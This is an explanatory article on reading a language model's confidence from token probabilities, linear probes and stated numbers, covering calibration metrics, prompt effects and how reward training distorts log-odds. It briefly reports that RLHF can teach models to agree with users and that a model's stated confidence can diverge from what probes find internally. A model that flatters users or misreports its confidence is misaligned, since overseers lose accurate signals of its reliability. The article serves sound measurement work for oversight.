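# Reading a language model's beliefs from token probabilities, linear probes and stated confidence

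## What are the three readings of a model's confidence, and on what scales do they lie?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. People who rely on a model's answers or oversee it often want to know how strongly it believes what it has written. A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. Researchers can't observe a model's credence directly, so they estimate it in one of three ways. They take the probability the model gives to the words of an answer (the token probability), train a small classifier on the numbers inside the network (a linear probe), or ask the model to write a number for how sure it is (its stated confidence).

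Suppose an overseer asks a model, "Is Lake Baikal deeper than Lake Tanganyika?" The model correctly answers "Yes" with a token probability of 0.97, and a probe on the model gives 0.81. When the overseer asks for a percentage, the model writes "90%". These figures are invented, but real readings also disagree. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) took several readings from the same conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The model's stated confidence fell as the user kept sending messages, while the token probability of its answers often rose on the same turns.

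### From logits to a token probability

The last layer of a language model produces one raw score for each token, its logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, as Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, write it out:

p(token) = exp(logit of that token) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

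The resulting probabilities each lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. They depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves them unchanged.

In the Baikal case, let the logit of "Yes" be 18.2 and that of "No" 14.7. Over the whole vocabulary "Yes" might get 0.80 and "No" 0.024, with the rest going to openings such as "It" or "Lake". An overseer who wants a yes/no reading usually drops the rest and renormalises, and 0.80 / 0.824 gives the 0.97. That number therefore already contains a choice about which tokens count as answers. With two tokens left, softmax reduces to the sigmoid function of the difference between their logits:

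p(Yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(18.2 − 14.7))) = 0.97

Most answers are longer than one token. A model generates text one token at a time, drawing each from a new probability distribution. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) gives the example of the question "Who directed Fight Club?", to which a model may generate "David", add it to the text, and then generate "Fincher". The probability of the whole answer is the product of the token probabilities, so it falls quickly as the answer gets longer. Fifty tokens at 0.8 each have a joint probability of about 0.000014. Many researchers therefore take the geometric mean, p^(1/T) for an answer with T tokens and joint probability p, which is 0.8 for the same fifty tokens. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists single-token probability, sequence likelihood, length-normalised likelihood and inverse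 perplexity as forms of token confidence in use. On a long answer, single-token probability and sequence likelihood can differ by orders of magnitude.

Token probabilities can also measure a model's confidence indirectly. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a model propose an answer, then asked whether that answer was true, and took the probability of the token "True" as the reading, which they named P(True). It is the probability of a verdict on the answer rather than of the answer itself. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) computes P(True) from the probabilities of two option letters, averaged over both orders of the options, and warns that the result is not a probability of being correct until someone recalibrates it on labelled questions.

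### What a linear probe computes

As text passes through the network, each layer represents each token by a long list of numbers, its activations. A linear probe takes one such list, h, multiplies each entry by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant b, and passes the sum through the sigmoid:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and the sum of 1.45 in the Baikal example gives 0.81. To find w and b, researchers collect activations for examples with known labels, then adjust w and b until the probe gives the right labels high probability, usually with a penalty on large weights. This leaves the language model unchanged. Researchers also have to choose which layers and tokens to use. Tran averages the last layer's activations over the tokens of the answer, while *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*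 (2026) fits a separate probe at each layer, on the final token of a prompt about confidence.

The same formula can give the probability of different things, depending on the training labels, so an overseer who finds "0.81" in a log file needs to know the labels to interpret it. In *Future Confidence Distillation*, the label is whether the model's answer was correct. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) trained probes to predict whether ten sampled answers to a question would disagree more than usual. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), the same sigmoid gives the probability that a sentence is grammatical.

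Some probes do not end in a sigmoid. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses several whose raw scores are not probabilities, and fits a second model to convert them into probabilities of "true", "false" and "neither". The paper adds that good calibration would still not establish that these numbers are the language model's own credences.

### A stated number is also text

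When a model writes "90%", the digits come out of the same softmax as any other words. In *ConfTuner* (2025), a method for training models to state their confidence, the model completes "Confidence: " with one of the tokens 0 to 100, and a softmax over the logits of those tokens alone gives a distribution over possible statements. For Baikal, the distribution might put 0.55 on 90, 0.30 on 95, 0.10 on 80 and 0.05 on 99. A model that always writes its most likely token would then print 90, while one that samples would print 95 about 30% of the time. The 0.55 is the probability of writing "90", not the model's credence in its answer about Baikal.

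An overseer with access to the logits can use the whole distribution instead of one draw. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) does this for a number that begins "0.", with a softmax over the ten digits d that could follow:

c = sum over d of P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05)

Each digit stands for the middle of its interval, so this reading can only range from 0.05 to 0.95. The paper classifies the method as token probability, although the tokens are those of a stated number. The names used in this literature do not reliably show which channel a study used. For example, P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, was usually computed by Kadavath and colleagues with a trained classifier on top of the model, whereas Moon obtained it by prompting.

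A model can also state its confidence in words, which the researcher then has to map to numbers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) uses seven labels from "very low" to "very high" and spaces them evenly from 0 to 1, so "very high" means certainty.

### Belief in a claim, trust in an answer, and the chance of a string

Even a perfectly accurate reading can mislead someone who mistakes it for a measure of something else. Credence in a claim is about the world, such as whether Baikal is the deeper of two lakes. Confidence in an answer is about whether what the model wrote is correct. The probability of a string is only about how likely the model is to produce that text.

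*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) separates three cases using a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. A model that is just continuing text about the coin gives "heads" a probability that reflects how people write about coins, including any habit of mentioning heads more often. A model instructed to predict the toss should answer "heads" every time, with a token probability near 1, to be right as often as possible. The right output is 0.7 only when the question asks for the probability itself. Wagner and Abend conclude that reading token probabilities as probabilities of events is a category error, and that much of the overconfidence reported in the literature comes from it.

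A string's probability can track correctness, but nothing in its definition guarantees that it will. Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest models, choosing among lettered options, gave the letters probabilities close to the frequencies with which those options were correct. The lettered format mattered because, without visible options, paraphrases compete for the same probability. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives a clinical example in which a model assigns 0.45 to "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation", then 0.20 and 0.40 when the prompt is reworded. The most likely phrase changes, but both phrases express the same state of the patient and their sum stays at 0.60. Dixon treats even that sum as a measurement that needs calibrating before it can be used as the probability of that state.

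On a yes/no question, a coherent model's confidence in its answer determines its credence in the claim. If it answers "No" with confidence 0.9, its credence in the claim is 0.1. On an open question, confidence in one answer doesn't determine how the remaining credence is spread. If the model names Tanganyika as Africa's deepest lake with confidence 0.4, the remaining 0.6 could lie on one rival or on twenty. Kadavath and colleagues define the true value of P(IK) as the fraction of sampled answers that are correct, so it can differ from confidence in a particular answer. A model that samples "Tanganyika" six times in ten has a true P(IK) of 0.6, but it can consistently give that answer a P(True) of 0.95 when shown it.

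Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense showed six models identical answers to multiple-choice questions, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. A model's credence in the claim should be the same in both cases, but P(True) was on average 0.16 higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, and stated percentages were 0.18 higher. A reading taken on a model's own answer is therefore a poor measure of its credence in the claim itself.

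It is an open question whether language models have credences at all. Keeling and Street argue that researchers mean it literally when they attribute credences to models, that models plausibly have credences but the evidence is inconclusive, and that current methods might give false answers even if they do. *Are language models rational?* (2024) considers avoiding the question by defining a model's credence in a claim as the probability it assigns to "yes" as the next token after being asked whether the claim is true. This definition covers every claim, but it ties credence to one way of asking, and adding instructions to the question changes the text that the model is continuing.

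### Why log-odds are the better ruler

Probability is an awkward scale for comparing strong beliefs. A claim with probability p has odds of p/(1−p), so a probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)), and range from minus infinity to plus infinity. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, and 0.1 is as far below zero as 0.9 is above it.

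| Probability | Odds | Log-odds | Rise in probability from the row above | Rise in log-odds from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0 | | |
| 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 2.20 | 0.4 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 4.60 | 0.09 | 2.40 |
| 0.999 | 999 to 1 | 6.91 | 0.009 | 2.31 |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 to 1 | 9.21 | 0.0009 | 2.30 |

The steps in probability shrink to almost nothing, while the steps in log-odds stay about the same size. Evidence adds up in log-odds. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is ten times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false multiplies the odds by ten, which adds 2.30 to the log-odds whatever the starting probability. This evidence raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.91 and a probability of 0.99 to 0.999. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 therefore takes slightly more evidence than going from 0.5 to 0.9, although the first change is barely visible on a chart of probabilities.

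The choice of scale can change which readings seem to agree. For Baikal, the stated confidence of 0.90 is closer to the token probability of 0.97 (a gap of 0.07) than to the probe's 0.81 (a gap of 0.09). In log-odds, the stated confidence is 2.20, the token probability is 3.48 and the probe's reading is 1.45, so the stated confidence is closer to the probe's reading.

Token probabilities and linear probes can both be read directly as log-odds. For a two-token reading, the log-odds is the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits. *HalluTracer* (2026), which averages probe scores over layers, points out that w·h + b is also a log-odds when the probe is trained by logistic regression. Both readings can take any value, though their extreme values are not necessarily accurate. Confidence stated in whole percents is limited to fixed steps, and it jumps from log-odds of 4.60 at 99% to infinity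 at 100%. The digit-averaging method in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* reaches only 2.94.

### Calibration, discrimination and how to score them

A channel is calibrated if its numbers match how often claims are true, so that 70% of the claims it puts at 0.7 are true. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a model's forecasts with a stated confidence of 0.93 were right only 70% of the time, so its stated confidence was miscalibrated. A channel discriminates well if it gives true claims higher readings than false ones, even if it is miscalibrated.

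For example, a channel might give 0.9 to five claims, four of which are true, and 0.6 to five others, two of which are true.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the readings into bins, measures the gap in each bin between the average reading and the fraction that is true, and averages the gaps weighted by bin size:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of claims in bin) × |fraction true − mean reading|

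Here the ECE is 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.15. The choice of bins is a convention that varies between papers, so small differences in ECE between them mean little. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions in each. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) used ten bins of equal width and an eleventh for readings of exactly 1.

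The Brier score is the mean of (p − y)², where y is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The log score is the mean of −ln(probability given to the actual outcome). Lower is better for both, and for the ten claims the Brier score is 0.225 and the log score is 0.649. Both are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its actual probability. They differ for probabilities near 0 and 1, where a single mistake adds at most 1 to the Brier total but has no upper limit under the log score.

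AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher reading than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. The six true and four false claims make 24 pairs. The true claim has the higher reading in 12 pairs, the same reading in 10 and the lower reading in 2, so AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. Random readings give 0.5.

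Changing the numbers while leaving the claims alone moves these scores in different ways:

| Readings for the two groups | ECE | Brier | Log score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, as first given | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.649 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 and 0.4, the true frequencies | 0.000 | 0.200 | 0.587 | 0.71 |
| 0.988 and 0.692, log-odds doubled | 0.240 | 0.260 | 0.873 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 for every claim | 0.000 | 0.240 | 0.673 | 0.50 |

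The second and third rows rescale the readings in the first without changing their order. AUROC depends only on order, so it stays the same, while ECE falls from 0.15 to zero in one row and rises to 0.24 in the other. A recalibration map is a function fitted to data that converts raw readings into calibrated probabilities. If it is strictly increasing, it too can change ECE but not AUROC.

Temperature scaling multiplies all logits by one positive number. Mattei and Loureiro show that this never changes the order of the options within a question. With three or more options, though not with two, it can change how questions rank by the probability of their top answer. If one question has option probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another has 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26, doubling the logits raises the top probabilities to 0.51 and 0.63. The second question then ranks above the first, so AUROC may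 change.

The last row of the table is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling true claims from false ones. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated this at scale, and a constant 0.5 scored an ECE of 0.00, a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.50. The Brier score reflects this problem because it equals calibration error minus resolution plus uncertainty. Resolution measures how far the share of true claims in each group spreads around the base rate, which is the share across all claims. The original readings score 0.025 − 0.040 + 0.240 = 0.225, whereas the constant has zero resolution.

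Ghosh and colleagues found a milder version of this in real models. On 842 questions, after calibration, stated confidence had the best ECE (0.037), followed by a probe (0.050) and agreement among sampled answers (0.070). But the stated confidence values clustered near the base rate, and their resolution was half that of sampling agreement. The Brier scores reversed the ranking, with 0.147 for agreement, 0.152 for the probe and 0.171 for stated confidence.

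In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) report the opposite failure, where the scores rank answers well but have the wrong values. They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from its premises. Half the conclusions were valid, but the model answered YES every time. The difference between its YES and NO logits still ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887, but it was always on the YES side of zero, even for invalid conclusions. Shifting the cut-off by a single amount, fitted on other logical structures, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. A linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.964, and no monotone rescaling of the logit difference could have closed the gap between the two AUROCs.

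## What does a token probability measure, and what distorts it?

A token probability measures how likely a model is to produce a string after a given text, called the scoring context. To turn this probability into a credence, an overseer has to decide which string to score, how to combine its tokens, which alternatives to count and which strings mean the same thing. Prompts and training also distort the estimate, and some distortions change which answers look most certain.

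### From a string to a claim

A model that answers "Lake Tanganyika" when asked for Africa's deepest lake could also have written "Tanganyika" or "It's Lake Tanganyika", and each string has its own probability. Kim and Kang's rule for comparing token probability with stated confidence, given in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, is that both measures and the correctness label must concern the same answer. Scoring a dataset's reference answer instead of what the model wrote breaks this rule and can make token probabilities look more informative than they are. When Kim and Kang did this deliberately, the mean token score fell from 0.732 to 0.273 in the prompt that had produced the model's answers, but AUROC rose from 0.757 to 0.783. AUROC rose because the reference string gets a high probability mostly when the model has given that answer or something close to it.

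The next choice is how to combine the token probabilities. Suppose a model answers "Lake Tanganyika" in three tokens, "Lake" with probability 0.9, "Tang" with 0.5 and "anyika" with 1.0. The rival answer, "Lake Malawi", has two tokens, "Lake" with 0.9 and "Malawi" with 0.5. Both answers have a joint probability of 0.45, but the geometric mean is 0.77 for "Lake Tanganyika" and 0.67 for "Lake Malawi", because the forced ending "anyika" raises the average without adding information. The two means sum to more than 1, so they can't be the probabilities of two competing answers. The first-token probability is 0.9 for both, since both begin with "Lake". In Kim and Kang's data, switching between the geometric mean and the first-token probability changed the difference in ECE between token and stated confidence by 0.05 to 0.06 on average.

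Renormalising over a fixed list of options requires a probability for each one, which commercial interfaces don't always supply. For GPT-4o, Michael and colleagues could see only the five most likely tokens, so they gave any missing option a probability of 0. They expected this to have little effect on their calibration scores. But a probability of 0 is minus infinity on the log-odds scale, and Dixon treats a missing phrase as unknown rather than impossible.

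Renormalising also hides how much probability the options had originally. A reading of 0.97 means less if "Yes" and "No" together had 2% of the probability than if they had 90%. Dixon proves a bound that shows why. Suppose the listed options have at least a share m of the probability, and e is the total error from phrases in the wrong group and from inaccurate phrase probabilities. Then the absolute errors in the renormalised probabilities sum to at most 2e/m. With e = 0.03, the limit is 0.075 when m is 0.8 and 0.30 when m is 0.2. An overseer should therefore record the options' total probability next to the renormalised reading.

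The last step is to add up the probabilities of phrases with the same meaning. In Dixon's clinical example, "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" have a combined probability of 0.60, divided differently between them under two wordings of the prompt. Dixon calls the rule that assigns phrases to states a semantic map. Researchers have to fix this map before testing and include a category for phrases that express none of the states. In a fuller version of the example, "routine follow-up" has a probability of 0.25, "insufficient information" 0.10 and everything else 0.05. Calibration on cases with known answers might then change the grouped probabilities to 0.51 for urgent, 0.48 for routine and 0.01 for insufficient information.

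Answers to open-ended questions can be phrased in too many ways to list. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) instead sampled 50 responses to each question, reduced each response to a short answer, and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. This estimates the same sum over strings, but with 50 samples the estimate can only be a multiple of 0.02.

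### Tests against exact probabilities

Dixon compared grouped token probabilities with exact probabilities in 520 scenarios. The scenarios came from a statistical model with three possible states, so Bayes' rule gives the exact posterior, the probability of each state given the evidence. Dixon presented every scenario five times to each of two small OpenAI models, which answered with one of three codes. Dixon used 240 scenarios to fit a linear map from token log-odds to the exact log-odds and kept 100 for the final test.

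The map worked fairly well on the test scenarios. The mean Jensen–Shannon error, a distance between distributions that is zero when they match, was 0.039 for one model and 0.037 for the other. Regions meant to contain the exact posterior 90% of the time did so in 94% and 90% of cases. The results look worse on a log-odds scale, which gives heavy weight to errors near 0 and 1. The root-mean-square error on that scale was still about 2 units for both models. At least 98% of the squared error was the same in all five repeats, so repeating the question would not have removed it.

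The entropy of the raw token probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread, had a correlation of about −0.001 with the entropy of the exact posterior. After calibration the correlation was 0.742. In the fitted maps, a change of one unit in the true log-odds moved the token log-odds by at least 1.8 units, so the raw values exaggerated the changes. They also scattered around the fitted line by more than 7 units, which is a factor of over a thousand in odds.

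Dixon then changed the prompts for 24 of the scenarios without changing the information in them. After rewording, the result stayed within a preset margin in 94% of cases for one model and in all cases for the other. Putting the evidence before the definitions of the states lowered these rates to 71% and 81%. In a separate test with 12 scenarios per model, contradictory evidence moved the estimate in the right direction at least 95% of the time.

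These tests used a closed list of codes that held almost all the probability, an easier setting than free text. Dixon's other experiment used phrases about 200 short market commentaries, with manually audited labels for four states such as "risk-on" and "unsure". The phrase probabilities gave the right state 88.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for probabilities that the same model printed as numbers, and their Brier score was 0.144 lower (lower is better). This supports using token probabilities where researchers can define the states and calibrate on labelled cases.

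### The same answer in different contexts

Dixon's prompts all asked for the same kind of output, but Kim and Kang show how much a token probability can change when the instruction changes. They tested five open instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets (TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and MMLU), for a total of 20 settings with 734 to 1,155 questions each. Each model first gave its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed, and computed the answer's geometric-mean token probability after several other prompts.

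| Text before the answer | Mean token score | AUROC of the token score |
|---|---|---|
| The question, then "Answer:", all in the user's message | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| The question; the model's reply starts with "Answer:" | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| An instruction to give only a short guess; the reply starts with "Answer:" | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| The original prompt, which also asks for a probability; the reply starts with "Guess:" | 0.732 | 0.757 |

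The same answers look doubtful after the bare question and fairly certain after the original prompt. The difference doesn't show up in ECE, which is 0.309 in the first row and 0.308 in the last. The mean token score was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 settings after the bare question, but above accuracy in all 20 after the original prompt.

Which channel looks better also depends on the context. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 throughout, which is higher than the token score's in the first row of the table and lower than the token score's in the last. After the bare question, the two channels differed in ECE by 0.304 on average, and moving to the original prompt shifted that difference by 0.287. For AUROC, the difference was 0.145 and the shift was 0.189. Under each measure, the better channel changed in 8 of the 20 settings, counting only changes supported by the confidence intervals.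 Two careful studies of the same answers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which channel to trust if they used different contexts.

Most of the change comes from the instruction to answer briefly, probably because a chat model often replies to a bare question with a full sentence. The lone word "Tanganyika" is then an unlikely way to begin, even if the model is sure of the answer. Results on multiple-choice questions fit this explanation. Even the simpler prompt for those questions asks for a single letter, and ECE shifted by at most 0.057 for four of the five models. The exception was Qwen3.5-9B, whose ECE shifted by 0.343 on SciQ and 0.148 on MMLU.

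An answer also tends to score higher after the prompt that produced it, because the models always chose the most likely next token. Kim and Kang collected a second set of answers by instructing the models to give only a short guess. The two sets had almost the same mean score after the bare question, but after the original prompt, the answers it had produced scored 0.187 higher than the second set. An overseer who sets a threshold using a model's own answers therefore can't apply it to answers from elsewhere.

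The shift was at least as large in four bigger models with up to 72 billion parameters. It also depends on other choices, such as how strictly researchers mark answers. Requiring an exact match with the reference answer changed the ECE difference between the channels by 0.181 after the bare question, but by only 0.005 after the original prompt. Kim and Kang recommend reading the token score in the prompt where it will be used, and reporting the full prompt, the marking rule and the way of combining tokens.

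### Why rescaling cannot restore a ranking

The change in AUROC shows that the context changes how answers rank, not just how high they score, so a recalibration map can't correct for it. For example, a true answer might score 0.10 after the bare question and 0.80 after the original prompt, while a false answer scores 0.20 and then 0.60. No strictly increasing function of the bare-question scores can rank the true answer higher. A function that swaps the two would also swap every other pair of answers with those scores, including pairs that were in the right order. And if two answers both score 0.15 after the bare question, any function of that score gives them the same value, even if the original prompt separates them.

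Kim and Kang confirmed this by fitting a separate recalibration map in each context. The Brier score after recalibration was 0.196 for the bare question and 0.170 for the original prompt, so the bare question had lost information that the map could not recover. Using one context's map in the other was much worse. With isotonic regression, which fits the best non-decreasing function, this raised the Brier score by 0.124 in one direction and 0.149 in the other.

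### Base models and post-trained models

Kim and Kang's main results all come from assistant models, which developers make by training a base model to follow instructions (post-training). A base model has only learned to predict text. When Kim and Kang repeated the comparison on base versions of their models, the average shift in ECE was about half as large, at 0.140, although many base-model answers ignored the requested format and were excluded. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) similarly found that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to paraphrases than the base version.

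Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for responses that people prefer. Kadavath and colleagues in 2022 and OpenAI in 2023 reported that it damages the calibration of token probabilities, which led to the view that base models are better calibrated than RLHF-trained ones. Later work has explained the finding and tested it on newer models.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain why a base model should be calibrated. Its training minimises the log score of the next token. Suppose that on questions where the model gives its top answer a probability of 70%, that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of every string that expresses the top answer on those questions would improve the log score. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in its top answers exactly when no such adjustment helps. They conjecture that training makes these adjustments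 whenever they are easy to learn. For an adjustment to be easy to learn, the model must represent how likely it is to give each answer before it starts writing.

Their experiments, more than 650 evaluations on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly agree. Nearly all base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, and size made little difference. Many post-trained models were overconfident. A comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B suggests that the training objective matters. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example responses were better calibrated than a version also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

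Chat models usually answer in a chat format, which could itself have raised their ECE. To separate the effect of the format from that of post-training, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six post-trained models on multiple-choice questions with and without the chat format. The mean ECE was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the post-trained models without the chat format and 0.220 with it, so most of the increase came from post-training. The increase varied widely between models, with ECE rising from 0.06 to 0.42 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 but only from 0.06 to 0.11 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, so an overseer can't use one model's correction for another.

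### How a reward tilts the log-odds

A simple model of reinforcement learning shows how a small preference can become near-certainty. Let π₀(y) be the probability of response y before training, π(y) its probability afterwards, and r(y) its reward. Training seeks a high average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from π₀, the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) under π, multiplied by a positive number β:

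maximise: sum over y of π(y) r(y) − β × sum over y of π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution. The probabilities must sum to 1, which adds a multiplier λ. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β (ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

and therefore

ln π(y) = ln π₀(y) + r(y)/β + c

where c is the same for every response. Subtracting this equation for answer B from the one for answer A removes c:

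ln(π(A)/π(B)) = ln(π₀(A)/π₀(B)) + (r(A) − r(B))/β

So A's advantage over B in log-odds grows by the difference in reward divided by β. Suppose a base model splits 60/40 between A and B, the reward for A is higher by 0.3, and β is 0.1. The log-odds start at ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 and rise by 3 to 3.41, which is a probability of about 97%. The result depends heavily on β:

| β | Shift in log-odds | Probability of A after training |
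|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 67% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 97% |
| 0.05 | 6 | 99.8% |

The model has learned nothing new about whether A is true. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the same solution as a Bayesian update, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. This is a sound way to update a credence only if the reward is evidence about the claim, and a rater's preference for a confident tone is not evidence about the claim.

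Even a perfectly accurate reward distorts the probabilities. Suppose a calibrated base model can't tell many questions apart, so it gives answer A 60% and B 40% on all of them, and A is right 60% of the time. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, A's average reward is 0.2 higher than B's. With a KL penalty weight of β = 0.1, training raises A's log-odds by 0.2/0.1 = 2 and its probability to 92%, although A is still right only 60% of the time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the distortion to the goal of maximising average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts.

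An overseer could undo this distortion, because the shift grows steadily with the original probability and leaves the ranking intact. The distortion is harder to undo when the reward favours some answers for reasons unrelated to truth. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes, for example, that RLHF can teach models to agree with users. Suppose an answer at 55% gets an extra reward of 0.1 for agreeing with the user. With β = 0.1, it rises to 77% and overtakes an answer at 60% that got no extra reward. Rescaling the token probabilities won't restore the original ranking.

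Rewards for style can also change the probability of a meaning. Suppose that in Dixon's example "urgent review" has probability 0.45, "immediate escalation" has 0.15, and routine phrases have 0.40. If raters give "immediate escalation" 0.1 more reward because it sounds decisive, and β is again 0.1, its weight grows by a factor of e. The total probability of urgent phrases then rises from 0.60 to 0.68, although the raters had no preference between judging the case urgent and judging it routine.

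A reward may also favour text to which the original model already assigns high probability. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) shows that such a reward acts like a change of temperature on the original model. It multiplies the original log-odds by a constant as well as shifting them, which gives extra probability to answers that were already likely.

### How closely real training fits the formula

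The formula gives the optimal solution to one objective, which real training may not reach. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls the formula an idealised form of reinforcement learning. The paper applies it directly by reweighting 8,192 sampled responses to each prompt, so it does not show that a trained network reaches the same solution.

Developers estimate the KL penalty from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares common ways of doing this. The version in GRPO, a popular algorithm for training models to reason, biases the model's updates, so it does not optimise the objective above. In another version, the effect of the penalty averages to zero, so training should behave as if there were no penalty, whatever the value of β. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit penalties often change little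 compared with stopping training early. β may therefore be a poor guide to how far the log-odds have moved.

Reinforcement learning is also only part of post-training. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measured how far the output probabilities of OLMo-2, a model whose training pipeline is public, were from a distribution it was supposed to sample from after each stage of training. The distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after fine-tuning on example responses, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. About two fifths of the increase came from fine-tuning on examples, which uses no reward, so the formula can't explain that part. The Mistral result, where fine-tuning on examples did less harm, doesn't necessarily conflict with this, because sampling from a given distribution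 is a different task from being right as often as one's confidence implies.

The formula therefore helps explain why small preferences can produce extreme token probabilities. It is a poor way to correct a particular model's probabilities, because an overseer would need the reward for each answer and the effective β, and usually has neither. Measuring the miscalibration on labelled questions is more reliable.

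Post-training can improve output probabilities. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned 12 models on prompts that asked for samples from mathematical distributions. The models' output probabilities came much closer to the intended ones, even for kinds of distribution absent from the training data. But a model that samples well from a stated distribution may still be overconfident about facts.

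### When the model reasons before it answers

Many current models write out their reasoning before the final answer, so the answer's token probability is computed with that reasoning in the context. If the reasoning ends with "therefore the answer should be C", the next token is almost certain to be C, and its probability mostly measures whether the model copies its own conclusion. Michael and colleagues had planned to compare token probabilities with stated confidence on this kind of output, but noticed this problem.

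The probability that the model answers C at all is an average over the different lines of reasoning it might write:

P(C) = sum over reasonings of P(reasoning) × P(C given that reasoning)

Suppose 70% of a model's attempts at a problem end with the answer C and 30% with D, and that the text of each attempt makes its own answer nearly certain. The answer's token probability at the end of any one attempt is then close to 1, even though the model answers C only 70% of the time. To estimate how often the model answers C, an overseer has to sample several attempts and count the answers.

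Counting sampled answers gives the right quantity, but it may still be miscalibrated. When Nakkiran and colleagues sampled base models that reasoned through maths problems, the most common answer was nearly always correct on grade-school questions but often had only a modest share of the samples, so the models looked underconfident. Post-trained models were also underconfident on these questions, but overconfident on competition-level ones. The theory predicts miscalibration in this setting, because a model that needs to work through a problem can't represent the probabilities of its final answers before it starts. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training small add-ons to predict the distribution of a base model's answers from the question alone. The models whose distributions were easy to predict this way were also better calibrated.

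## What does a linear probe's output measure, and what sets its scale?

A linear probe's output estimates how often its training label is positive among examples with similar activations. That label may be unrelated to what the model believes. The researcher also influences how far the output is from 0.5 by choosing the penalty on large weights and the mix of labels in the training data.

### A probe estimates how often its label applies

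Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to minimise the log score. Suppose some training examples have the same activations, and 70% of them have the label 1. An output of 0.7 then gives them an average log score of 0.611, and an output of 0.9 gives 0.765, so training pushes the output towards the true frequency. Real examples never share activations exactly, and the probe has only one weight per entry, so it matches frequencies only approximately.

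What a probe's output means depends on the label it was trained to predict. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, 44% of the forecasts with a stated confidence of 0.75 were correct. A probe trained on correctness should output about 0.44 on the activations behind those forecasts. A probe trained to predict the model's stated confidence should output 0.75, which would be just as accurate for its label. A probe trained on truth is typically run on statements that the researcher supplies, so its output isn't about the model's answers.

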